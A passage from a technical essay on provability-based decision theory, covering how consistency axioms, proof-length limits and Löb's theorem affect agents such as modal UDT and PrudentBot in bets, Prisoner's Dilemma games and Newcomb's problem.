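This does not contradict the result about evil problems, because the program is not a modal decision theory. A modal decision theory's formulas are fixed in advance, but this program chooses its axioms according to how the problem is written. An evil problem for the program would have to predict that choice. No provably extensional modal problem can do so, since the program wins all of them. A problem with access to more of arithmetic could run the program on the problem's own description, as in Skalse's argument. That description would then be more than a formula built from □, ⊥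 and action variables, so the program would have no nesting depth to count.

### Payoffs that depend on other facts

Consistency axioms are enough for modal decision problems because every fact that matters in them is about provability in PA. If the payoff depends on other sentences of arithmetic, there may be no n for which PA+n is enough. Barasz and colleagues mention the example of a bet on the consistency of all the theories PA+n combined. To handle this bet, the designer has to continue adding consistency axioms past the finite stages.

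Some payoffs lie beyond the consistency ladder altogether, like that of the switch that depends on Goodstein's theorem. The Paris–Harrington statement, a Π2 sentence about colouring finite sets, gives another example. Choose numbers e, c and m. According to the statement, there is a number n such that, however one assigns c colours to the e-element subsets of {1, …, n}, some set H of numbers up to n has three properties:

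- All e-element subsets of H have the same colour.
- H has at least m elements.
- H has at least as many elements as its smallest member.

Without the last condition, this is the finite version of Ramsey's theorem, which PA proves. The full statement is also true, but PA doesn't prove it because the necessary n grows too fast. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* explains that PA does not prove a Π2 statement of this kind if the numbers it asserts to exist eventually outgrow every computable function that PA can prove to have a value everywhere. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) notes that a version with only three colours is unprovable in PA, even with all true Π1 sentences as extra axioms.

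Suppose action 2 wins if the Paris–Harrington statement is true and action 1 wins if it is false. This problem is extensional, since only the action matters, but it is not a modal decision problem. The agent ought to take action 2. Suppose it searches for proofs in PA plus any set of true Π1 axioms that a program can list. Such theories include every PA+n and the later stages of the consistency ladder along an ordinary notation.

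All four of the agent's searches fail. If any succeeded, there would be a first one to do so. A true Σ1 sentence would state that this search succeeds, and true Π1 sentences would state that the earlier ones fail. PA with the true Π1 sentences would therefore prove which action the agent takes. Combined with the proof the agent found, this would give a proof of either the Paris–Harrington statement or its negation. The statement has no such proof, and neither does its negation, which is false and so cannot follow from true axioms. The agent therefore takes its default action, action 1, and loses.

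*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) shows that PA+1 cannot even prove that PA does not refute the Paris–Harrington statement. PA with uniform Σ1 reflection cannot prove this either, although it proves the statement itself. The Paris–Harrington statement is equivalent over PA to uniform Σ1 reflection, so proving that PA does not refute it would amount to proving that the reflection theory is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

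The agent can win the bet without that consistency proof. With uniform Σ1 reflection for PA as an axiom, it proves that action 2 wins and finds no proof that action 1 wins, so it takes action 2. If it found a proof that action 1 wins, it would take action 1, and its sound theory would have proved something false.

One reflection axiom also covers many similar bets. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, Goodstein's theorem and the other best-known mathematical statements that PA cannot prove are equivalent over PA to uniform Σ1 reflection, or 1-consistency. An agent with this axiom can therefore prove any of them and win a bet on it. Jeff Paris used a similar method to build more artificial statements that lack this equivalence. Harvey Friedman's monograph on the subject contains statements equivalent to the n-consistency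 of theories stronger than PA. For a bet on one of those, the designer would have to trust the stronger theory as well.

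## Problems that predict the agent, and games between agents

The optimality theorem applies when the outcome depends only on what the agent does. An outcome can also depend on what someone else proves about the agent before it acts. An opponent in a game may read the agent's source code, and a predictor may fill a box or leave it empty depending on the action it expects. Consistency axioms help in some of these cases, but in others the agent goes wrong for reasons that no added axiom removes.

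### PrudentBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that play this game once, after reading each other's source code. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Let A be the sentence that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. PA proves □A → A from FairBot's definition, so it proves A by Löb's theorem, and both copies cooperate.

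FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a fault rather than decency. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. Nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse.

To treat CooperateBot differently from FairBot, a program has to check how its opponent plays against a third party. Suppose program X's move depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so X cooperates with both.

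PrudentBot uses DefectBot as the third party. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. FairBot passes, but only because the check uses PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, so "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. PA+1 proves the negation of □⊥, which is Con(PA), but PA does not. "PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot" is also equivalent to □⊥, so if the second check used PA, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and its own copies.

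| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot with PA in both checks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Using PA+1 in both checks loses the gain again. The program then cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is inconsistent, which PA+1 cannot disprove. The second check therefore needs a stronger theory than the first. A wider gap between the two theories lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. For example, a version of FairBot that searches in PA+1 fails PrudentBot's second check, and both programs defect. If PrudentBot uses PA+2 for that check, they both cooperate. The change does not make PrudentBot exploitable, because the first check still requires a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it.

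### Opponents that defeat every fixed theory

Barasz and colleagues also describe a family of opponents called WaitFairBot. The Kth member cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA+K is in fact consistent, one might expect this program to play like an ordinary FairBot. But for every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, all members with large enough K defect. (A modal agent is a program whose move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, against it and against simpler modal agents.)

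Ranks give a short proof, since a boxed sentence depends only on lower ranks.

1. The consistency of PA+K fails at ranks 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects there, exactly as DefectBot does.
2. A modal agent's move at rank K depends only on what its opponent does at lower ranks. At rank K it therefore makes the same move against WaitFairBot as against DefectBot.
3. If the agent defects against DefectBot, it does so at every rank from some point on. Choose K beyond that point. The agent then defects against WaitFairBot at rank K.
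4. PA+K therefore does not prove that the agent cooperates, so WaitFairBot defects.

A FairBot with enough axioms can still cooperate with any particular WaitFairBot. It and the Kth WaitFairBot cooperate if it searches for proofs in PA+(K+1), but not if it searches in PA+K. As with provably extensional problems, how large n must be in PA+n depends on the opponent, and no single n is enough for all of them.

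Extra axioms make no difference against some other opponents. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot, which always defects. More generally, if two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues think that programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but have no formal criterion that excludes them.

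### Two problems that no modal decision theory can both win

LaVictoire and Herreshoff worked out an even simpler conflict in decision problems with a predictor. The agent has two actions, a and b. In universe 1 the agent wins if PA proves that it takes a, and in universe 2 it wins if PA proves that it takes b. A program that always takes a wins in universe 1, and one that always takes b wins in universe 2.

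**Theorem.** No modal decision theory wins in both universes.

In a modal decision theory, outcomes appear only inside boxes. Every boxed sentence holds at rank 0 in any universe, so the theory takes the same action at rank 0 in both universes. For PA to prove that the theory takes a, the theory must take a at every rank, including rank 0, and the same holds for b. If the theory takes a at rank 0, then PA cannot prove that it takes b, so it loses in universe 2. If it takes b at rank 0, it loses in universe 1 for the same reason.

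An agent can even miss the reward while taking the rewarded action. In universe 2, modal UDT that tries a before b takes a at ranks 0 and 1, and b from rank 2 on. So the agent actually takes b, and PA+2 proves this, but PA does not, so universe 2 gives no reward. Stronger axioms for the agent cannot help, because at rank 0 every proof search succeeds in every extension of PA.

The theorem depends on how a modal decision theory gets information about its problem. A program that reads the problem's description can take action a in universe 1 and action b in universe 2, and PA can prove that it does. A modal decision theory uses the same formulas in both universes and can tell the universes apart only by what it proves about their outcomes.

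In a comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, one reader suggests that a stronger predictor would make both universes winnable. The reader then considers N actions and N problems, where the agent wins the ith problem if PA+M proves that it takes action i, and conjectures that some decision theory wins all N problems if and only if M is at least N − 1.

For modal decision theories with two or more actions, the conjecture is false. At a given rank, "PA+M proves that the agent takes action i" means that the agent takes action i at every lower rank that is at least M. At rank M and below there are no such ranks, so the sentence holds for every i. The N problems then have the same outcome at every rank up to M, so the theory takes the same action at rank M in all of them. If PA+M proves that the theory takes action i, then the theory takes action i at rank M. The theory therefore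 wins at most one of the problems, however large M is.

### Predicting escalating modal UDT

Escalating modal UDT is surprisingly hard to predict. It moves from PA+n to PA+(n+1) after each failed search, and here it starts with PA+1.

LaVictoire conjectured that this agent would do well with a predictor that uses a much stronger theory, if the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and what the predictor proves about it. Specifically, the predictor would always prove which action the agent takes, and the agent would take the action that is best if the prediction is correct. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both claims with two environments in which the predictor uses PA+100.

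| Environment | α, if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β | α, otherwise | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the first environment, the agent first searches for a proof that α pays 10. If it found one, it would take α and the payoff would be 10. That would mean PA+100 proves the false statement that the agent takes β. Since PA+100 is sound, the search fails. The searches for proofs that β pays 10 and that α pays 5 also fail. The agent then proves that β pays 5 and takes β.

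PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes β. Up to rank 100, the sentence "PA+100 proves that the agent takes β" holds automatically, so α pays 10 at those ranks. The agent's first search therefore succeeds at every rank up to 101, and the agent takes α there. It takes β only from rank 102 on, so PA+102 is the weakest PA+n that proves the agent takes β. The predictor has about a hundred more consistency axioms than the agent but still cannot predict it, because the agent's reasoning involves the predictor's consistency.

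The failed prediction does not lower the agent's payoff there, since α would have yielded 0. The second environment refutes the other part of the conjecture. To prove that α yields 10, the agent would have to prove that PA+100 does not prove that it takes β. That requires the consistency of PA+100, which PA+1 cannot prove. The next two searches fail as before, and the agent takes β and gets 5. PA+100 proves in advance that the agent takes β, because the agent does so from rank 4 on. An agent that always takes α gets 10.

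A predictor that uses PA and all true Π1 sentences could always predict the agent, because it can prove the result of every search. But no program can list all true Π1 sentences, so such a predictor needs an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no program can decide.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Let the predictor do so if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only the opaque box, or "one-boxes". This is the problem on which Fallenstein and Soares's checking program exposed the mistake in their proof by hand. Modal UDT takes its default action. If it tries one-boxing before two-boxing, its choices by rank are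 as follows:

| Rank | First proof the agent finds | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing pays $1,001,000 | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing pays $1,000,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and up | none | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

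The opaque box stays empty whatever the agent's default action is, because the agent two-boxes at ranks 1 and 2 and so PA never proves that it one-boxes. An agent that one-boxes by default therefore gets nothing. Stronger axioms do not help here. If the agent uses PA+n and the predictor uses PA+m, then for every n and m the agent still takes its default action and the opaque box is still empty.

To see that one-boxing pays, the agent needs to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor can prove that it does. This can fail when the agent's search has no limit. The agent may one-box because infinitely long searches failed, and the predictor may be unable to prove that those searches failed.

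When the agent's search is limited, a step-by-step record of its run is always a proof of what it does. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses this fact to construct a problem where the agent wins. The agent examines proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound. The predictor searches all PA proofs, stops at the first one that settles the agent's action, and fills or empties the box accordingly.

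1. Suppose the agent one-boxes. Its run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes.
2. PA does not also prove that it two-boxes, because PA is consistent. The predictor therefore fills the box.
3. ZFC can carry out lines 1 and 2 in a short proof, so the agent proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.
4. The agent finds no proof of a better payoff. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, it would two-box, the predictor would leave the box empty, and ZFC would have proved something false.

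The agent one-boxes and gets the million. It doesn't need all of ZFC for this, because line 2 uses only Con(PA). An agent that searches in PA+1 also gets the million if its limit is large enough.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives a version without limits on proof length, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. The agent has an oracle for what ZFC proves, and the predictor has a stronger oracle for what follows from PA and all true Π1 sentences. This predictor can prove the result of every search the agent makes, so the argument works as before. According to the post, PA with uniform reflection could replace ZFC. Uniform Σ1 reflection is enough, because line 2 now requires that PA stays consistent when one adds true Π1 sentences, which is equivalent to uniform Σ1 reflection.

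The outcome changes if the predictor and the agent swap theories. Suppose the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and the agent searches all PA proofs. The agent can now calculate what the predictor did. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The agent two-boxes in both cases. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty. Gary Drescher described this kind of problem, in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent.

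A commenter on the post points out that the agent does not know that the predictor's theory is consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing pays nothing but does not prove that it pays a million. An agent without grounds for either conclusion ought to prove both or neither. Giving the agent axioms that establish the predictor's consistency would not change its choice, because an agent with any sound theory that extends PA can still calculate what is in the box. It therefore two-boxes and gets $1,000.

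### Judging an action the agent does not take

In all these problems, the agent judges an action i by what follows from Aᵢ, the sentence that it takes action i. The agent's choice is mathematically determined, so if it does not take action i, Aᵢ is false and could not have been true. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their own environment needs an account of such conditionals, and treat proof search as one attempt at such an account.

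For an agent like modal UDT, the implication Aᵢ → Uⱼ is provable if outcome j occurs in every model of PA in which the agent takes action i. When the agent does not actually take that action, all these models are nonstandard and may misrepresent what the action would lead to. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

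PA proves that action 1 pays 0, by the following argument. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves both that action 1 pays 10 and that the agent takes action 1. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0. PA does not prove that action 1 pays 10, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But PA is consistent, and a program that always takes action 1 gets 10. The informal conjecture was that proof length separates real consequences of an action from spurious ones. It fails here because PA proves the false consequence and does not prove the intuitively correct one.

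PA+1 is enough to correct this mistake. With it, the agent immediately proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes that action. The payoff depends only on the action, so the optimality theorem already implies that some consistency axiom suffices.

Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem lies outside the theorem. (In the original problem an agent chooses between $5 and $10.) Action 2 always leads to outcome 2, the middle one. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, 1, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst, 3:

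U₁ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁, U₂ ↔ A₂, U₃ ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁.

If an agent actually takes action 1, PA does not prove ¬A₁, so the agent gets the best outcome. Modal UDT in PA nevertheless takes action 2. At rank 0 every search succeeds, so it takes action 1, but □¬A₁ also holds there, so it gets outcome 3. At rank 1 it takes action 2 because A₂ → U₁, though actually false, holds at rank 0. From rank 2 on, its first successful search is for A₂ → U₂, so it takes action 2 again. Since it takes action 1 only at rank 0, where it gets the worst outcome, PA proves A₁ → U₃.

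This failure is harder to detect than the lost bet on the consistency of PA. In the bet, PA proves neither that action 1 wins nor that it loses, which indicates that the agent lacks information. In Fallenstein's variant, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. Fallenstein had earlier shown that modal UDT chooses well in such cases, if we judge each action by the outcome PA proves for it. By that standard its choice here is correct, because PA proves that the action it rejected leads to the worst outcome.

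The five-and-ten variant also differs from evil problems, because its agent misjudges its own options, while an agent that does badly on its own evil problem need not have. The optimality theorem compares an agent with another that takes its place, and on that comparison every agent does badly on its own evil problem. But if the agent itself had acted differently, the problem would have changed too, and the agent would still have missed the reward.

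### When stronger axioms help

Fallenstein says in one remark that modal UDT fails the five-and-ten variant even with a theory stronger than PA, and in another that the proof works only for PA and a stronger agent needs a correspondingly stronger problem. These remarks seem to conflict, and ranks show that the second is right.

If the problem stays the same but the agent searches in PA+1, the agent takes action 1 and gets outcome 1. At rank 1 its first search has no ranks to check, so it succeeds and the agent takes action 1. Because the agent also took action 1 at rank 0, □¬A₁ is false at rank 1 and action 1 brings the best outcome. The same happens at every later rank. If the problem also uses PA+1, action 1 is bad when PA+1 proves that the agent does not take it. This condition holds automatically at rank 1, so the agent gets the worst outcome there and takes action 2 from rank 2 on. In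 general, if the agent uses PA+n and the problem uses PA+m, the agent gets the best outcome exactly when n is greater than m.

The second PA+100 environment follows the same pattern. An escalating agent that starts at PA+101 takes α and gets 10, while one that starts at PA+100 does not. Raising the predictor's theory to PA+101 makes the agent that starts at PA+101 fail too.

Adding one more consistency axiom always reverses these losses, but weak axioms explain some of them better than others. They explain the loss when the payoff depends only on whether PA is consistent, because the added axiom supplies the missing fact about the world. They also explain PrudentBot's loss, because it needs Con(PA) to establish how its opponent plays. They explain the five-and-ten variant less well. The PA+1 agent succeeds there because it takes action 1, so it no longer has to judge that action from models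 in which PA is inconsistent. It still judges the actions it does not take in the same way, and a problem that refers to its new theory leads it to the same mistake. When a limited ZFC predictor faces an agent with unlimited search, this way of judging actions fails whatever sound theory the agent uses. The two universes are a separate case, since no modal decision theory wins in both, however it judges its actions.

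A valid proof can also lead an agent to a worse action when its axioms are true and settle every payoff. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* formalizes a worry that Fallenstein first raised. In its example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks a proof from a separate program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a yields u and every alternative yields at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise it works out the problem itself.

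Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5". The separate program searches for a proof of X and passes it to the agent. If X is provable, the agent receives the proof and takes action 1. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent takes no other action. The agent's theory can formalize this argument, so it proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. The program therefore finds the proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

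Modal UDT avoids this trap by starting with the best outcome, so it proves that the other action yields 10 before it looks for any proof about 5. But the trap can also arise without a malicious program. If working out the payoff of 10 takes a long calculation, the genuine proof that the other action is better becomes long, while the spurious proof stays short because it doesn't need that calculation. An agent that looks first at actions with short proofs may then find the spurious proof by accident. Stronger axioms do not rule out the spurious proof, because Löb's theorem also holds for the stronger theory.

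## Shorter proofs for agents with limited time

A program on a real computer has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so it can act only on those it finds before then. Stronger axioms can help it even with sentences that PA already proves, by making the proofs shorter. For example, an agent that searches proofs of up to 10,000 symbols can't use a theorem whose shortest PA proof has a million symbols, unless a new axiom cuts the proof to, say, 500.

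### Gödel's claim and the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem

Gödel stated the first result of this kind in 1936. He considered a sequence of theories that starts with PA. The second theory adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that for every computable function f, each theory has a theorem that takes more than f(n) steps to prove in that theory but only n steps in the next one, for some number n.

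Gödel never published a proof of his claim about proof lengths. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, credits Andrzej Mostowski, and later Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, with proving it for length in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, later gave the first publicly known proof for length in steps, for arithmetic with the usual symbols for addition and multiplication. Length in symbols is the better measure for an agent with limited time, because a single step can contain a formula too long to write down.

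Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that one new axiom is enough.

**Theorem.** Suppose no program can decide which sentences T + ¬φ proves. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof in T + φ with n symbols, for some n, but no proof in T with f(n) or fewer symbols.

The proof, which Pudlák (1998) gives in *The Lengths of Proofs*, is short:

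1. Suppose the theorem fails for some f, which we may take to be non-decreasing. Then every theorem of T with an n-symbol proof in T + φ has a proof in T with at most f(n) symbols.
2. For any sentence ψ, T + ¬φ proves ψ exactly when T proves "φ or ψ".
3. T + φ always has a short proof of "φ or ψ": write down the axiom φ, then weaken it. The length of φ and ψ gives a bound on the length of this proof.
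4. By line 1, if T proves "φ or ψ" at all, it does so within a length that a program can calculate in advance.
5. A program can check every possible proof up to that length. It can therefore decide whether T + ¬φ proves ψ, which contradicts the assumption.

Let T be PA and φ be Con(PA). PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, and no program can decide what a consistent extension of PA proves. So PA+1 shortens some proofs of PA's theorems by more than any computable function. The same speedup occurs for every sentence that PA does not prove, including the false sentence ¬Con(PA), so shorter proofs are not evidence that a new axiom is true.

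*A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* draws a further consequence.

The 2014 note concerns programs that try to decide whether a theorem of T + φ can be proved without φ. No program can do this for every theorem. If one could, another program could use it to find which theorems with short proofs in T + φ are also provable in T, then search for their proofs in T. That would give a computable bound on how much φ shortens proofs, which the theorem rules out.

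### A consistency statement with a million symbols

The theorem does not identify the statements whose proofs get shorter, but consistency statements with a length limit are explicit examples. Let Con(PA, n) state that no PA proof of a contradiction has fewer than n symbols. Unlike Con(PA), this statement covers only finitely many possible proofs, and PA proves it for each specific n.

Checking every candidate would make the proof impractically long. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million symbols, a number with 301,030 digits. Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that for some ε > 0 the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák found that it is, both for PA and for the usual axioms of set theory, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

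The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no PA proof with n or fewer symbols". If δ(n) had such a proof, PA could refute δ(n) by verifying that proof, using a number of symbols polynomial in n. PA would then be inconsistent. So δ(n) is true, and all its PA proofs have more than n symbols. This argument can be formalized briefly in PA, which gives a short derivation of δ(n) from Con(PA, nᵏ) for some fixed k. Any PA proof of Con(PA, nᵏ) must therefore have roughly n symbols or more.

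Pudlák proved the upper bound using partial truth definitions, as Artemov's selector proof does. A truth definition for formulas with fewer than n symbols is enough here, because a proof with fewer than n symbols contains only such formulas.

The proof is far shorter in PA+1. Con(PA) is the statement that Con(PA, x) holds for every x, so the proof only has to substitute n for x, and n takes about log₂ n symbols to write in binary.

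Pudlák later sharpened the lower bound to n/(log n)², for a calculus in which one may name an object after proving that it exists. For suitable theories with finitely many axioms, he also lowered the upper bound to a multiple of n. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds give these lengths:

| n | Without the consistency axiom, at least | Without it, at most (finitely many axioms) | With the consistency axiom |
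|---|---|---|---|
| one million | 2,500 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| one trillion | 630 million | one trillion | 40 |

PA has infinitely many axioms, so its upper bound is only some power of n. The figures show how the lengths grow, not exact counts, because the theorems don't specify the constants and each proof has a fixed overhead. *Goedel's Second*, which sketches the lower bound, also sets aside the subtler question of exact sizes in realistic formal systems.

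The gap widens if n has a short name. The expression 2^1,000,000 takes only a few symbols, so PA+1 still has a short proof of Con(PA, 2^1,000,000), but the shortest proof in PA has far too many symbols for any computer to store.

A designer can sometimes shorten proofs without trusting any new claim about the subject matter. Gödel–Bernays set theory, which adds classes to the standard set theory ZF, proves the same sentences about sets as ZF does. (Pudlák includes the axiom of choice in both.) Let N be a tower of n twos, which has 19,729 digits when n is five. Gödel–Bernays set theory can prove, in a number of symbols polynomial in n, that every proof of a contradiction in ZF has at least N symbols. Any proof of the same statement in ZF has at least N^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0. Daoud and Pakhomov (2025), in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, found a roughly double-exponential gap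 in proof length between two natural lists of axioms for the same theory, the arithmetic of addition without multiplication.

### What a limited agent does

In a variant of the one-switch example, the agent can search only proofs of up to L symbols, and the switch works if and only if Con(PA, n) is true. An agent that reasons in PA would flip the switch if it had unlimited time, but under this limit it does not when n is large enough compared with L. If it found a proof of "if the agent flips the switch, it reaches the goal", checking this proof in PA would confirm that the agent flips the switch. This would give a PA proof of Con(PA, n) only polynomially longer than L, and Friedman's lower bound rules out a proof that short.

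An agent that reasons in PA+1 with the same limit flips the switch, provided that L leaves room for the short proof. A shorter proof also takes less searching to find, because with a two-symbol alphabet each extra symbol doubles the number of candidate proofs.

An agent that reasons in PA is in a position much like the one Weaver complained about. Pudlák shows that PA has a short proof that Con(PA, n) is provable, so the agent can quickly establish that a proof exists, but it does not have time to find one. Adding Con(PA), which is equivalent to reflection for Π1 sentences, lets the agent infer directly that Con(PA, n) is true because it is provable.

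Limiting proof length also changes what PrudentBot needs to check how FairBot plays against DefectBot. If FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols, the check requires roughly Con(PA, k) instead of Con(PA). PA can then do the check if PrudentBot can search long enough proofs, and PA+1 can do it with a shorter proof.

A weaker theory may need very long proofs to show that a stronger one has no short proof of a contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves Con(S), then S has no proofs of length polynomial in n for Con(T, n), the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* considers someone who accepts only a weak system and asks for assurance about PA.

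If such conjectures hold, according to the 2018 paper, any proof shown to this person would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the limited consistency statements for one stronger theory, PA plus slow consistency, which lies strictly between PA and PA+1. Pudlák's conjecture must be very hard to prove, because it implies that P ≠ NP.

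### Provable consistency and optimal algorithms

An agent that may run only programs it has proved correct can also lose time by using a slow program when a faster one exists. *Consistency and Optimality*, by Chen, Flum and Müller, shows that Con(T) is necessary and sufficient for using the best of the programs that T proves correct.

Fix a yes-or-no problem that some program A₀ solves but that no program solves in polynomial time. Call one program as fast as another if its running time is at most a polynomial in the other's running time and the length of the input. For a theory T, build a program F(T) that works as follows:

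1. List the theorems of T.
2. Whenever T proves that some program B solves the problem, start running B alongside A₀ on the given input.
3. Keep running all the programs started so far, taking turns, and return the first answer that any of them gives.

F(T) is as fast as every program that T proves correct, and a finite list of true axioms is enough to prove this. But its answers are correct if and only if T is consistent. If a program B that T proves correct gave a wrong answer before A₀ finished, a finite calculation would show that B and A₀ disagree. T would then prove that they disagree, which contradicts its theorem that B is correct, so T would be inconsistent. Conversely, if T is inconsistent, it proves the correctness of a program that immediately answers yes to every input. F(T) then runs in polynomial time, and since no program solves the problem that quickly, some of F(T)'s answers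 are wrong.

So when T includes those axioms, any theory that extends T proves that F(T) solves the problem if and only if it proves Con(T). An agent that reasons in T will not run F(T), although F(T) is correct, but an agent that reasons in T plus Con(T) will. Chen and colleagues show that no weaker extension is enough, even if the agent may choose a different program that is equally fast.

Marcus Hutter had earlier built a similar "fastest" algorithm, and Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him that the proof system it searches cannot prove the algorithm correct. Leonid Levin's older method for search problems avoids this difficulty by running all programs in turn and checking each proposed solution, so it doesn't rely on proofs. An agent needs the consistency axiom only when it cannot check the answers directly.

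The phrase "as fast as" leaves out a delay that can be enormous, because F(T) cannot start B until it has found the proof that B is correct. Adding Con(T) also never produces a theory that proves the correctness of every correct program, since no true theory whose theorems a program can list does so. If ZFC is consistent, some problems have no fastest program, and every program that ZFC proves correct for them is much slower on some inputs than another correct program.

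The result assumes only that no program solves the chosen problem in polynomial time. Some problems are known to have this property, so the result does not depend on an open conjecture. Researchers often make stronger assumptions, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each with three variables or their negations. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation.

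Chen and colleagues do not use the hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect their theorem. For 3-SAT, the theorem needs P ≠ NP, which is still open because the new algorithms take more than polynomial time. The refutation also does not disprove Pudlák's conjecture about limited consistency statements, since it does not show that P = NP.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Löb's theorem is the reason two copies of FairBot cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the argument still works when each copy has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof with at most k characters, in a version of PA that allows abbreviations and writes numbers in binary.

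**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA ⊢ ∀k(□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number K, PA ⊢ p(k) for all k > K.

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof in PA must be to show that a given proof exists. Critch expects this length to be at most proportional to the length of the given proof in a realistic proof system. In that case, f only has to grow faster than any multiple of log k, where log k is about the number of characters needed to write k.

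The proof follows the ten lines for Löb's theorem and keeps track of proof lengths. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. Each time the argument combines two proofs, their lengths add up, and for large k the total stays below f(k). PA therefore proves that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) holds. This statement is equivalent to ψ(k), so PA has a single proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only about log k characters, so ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

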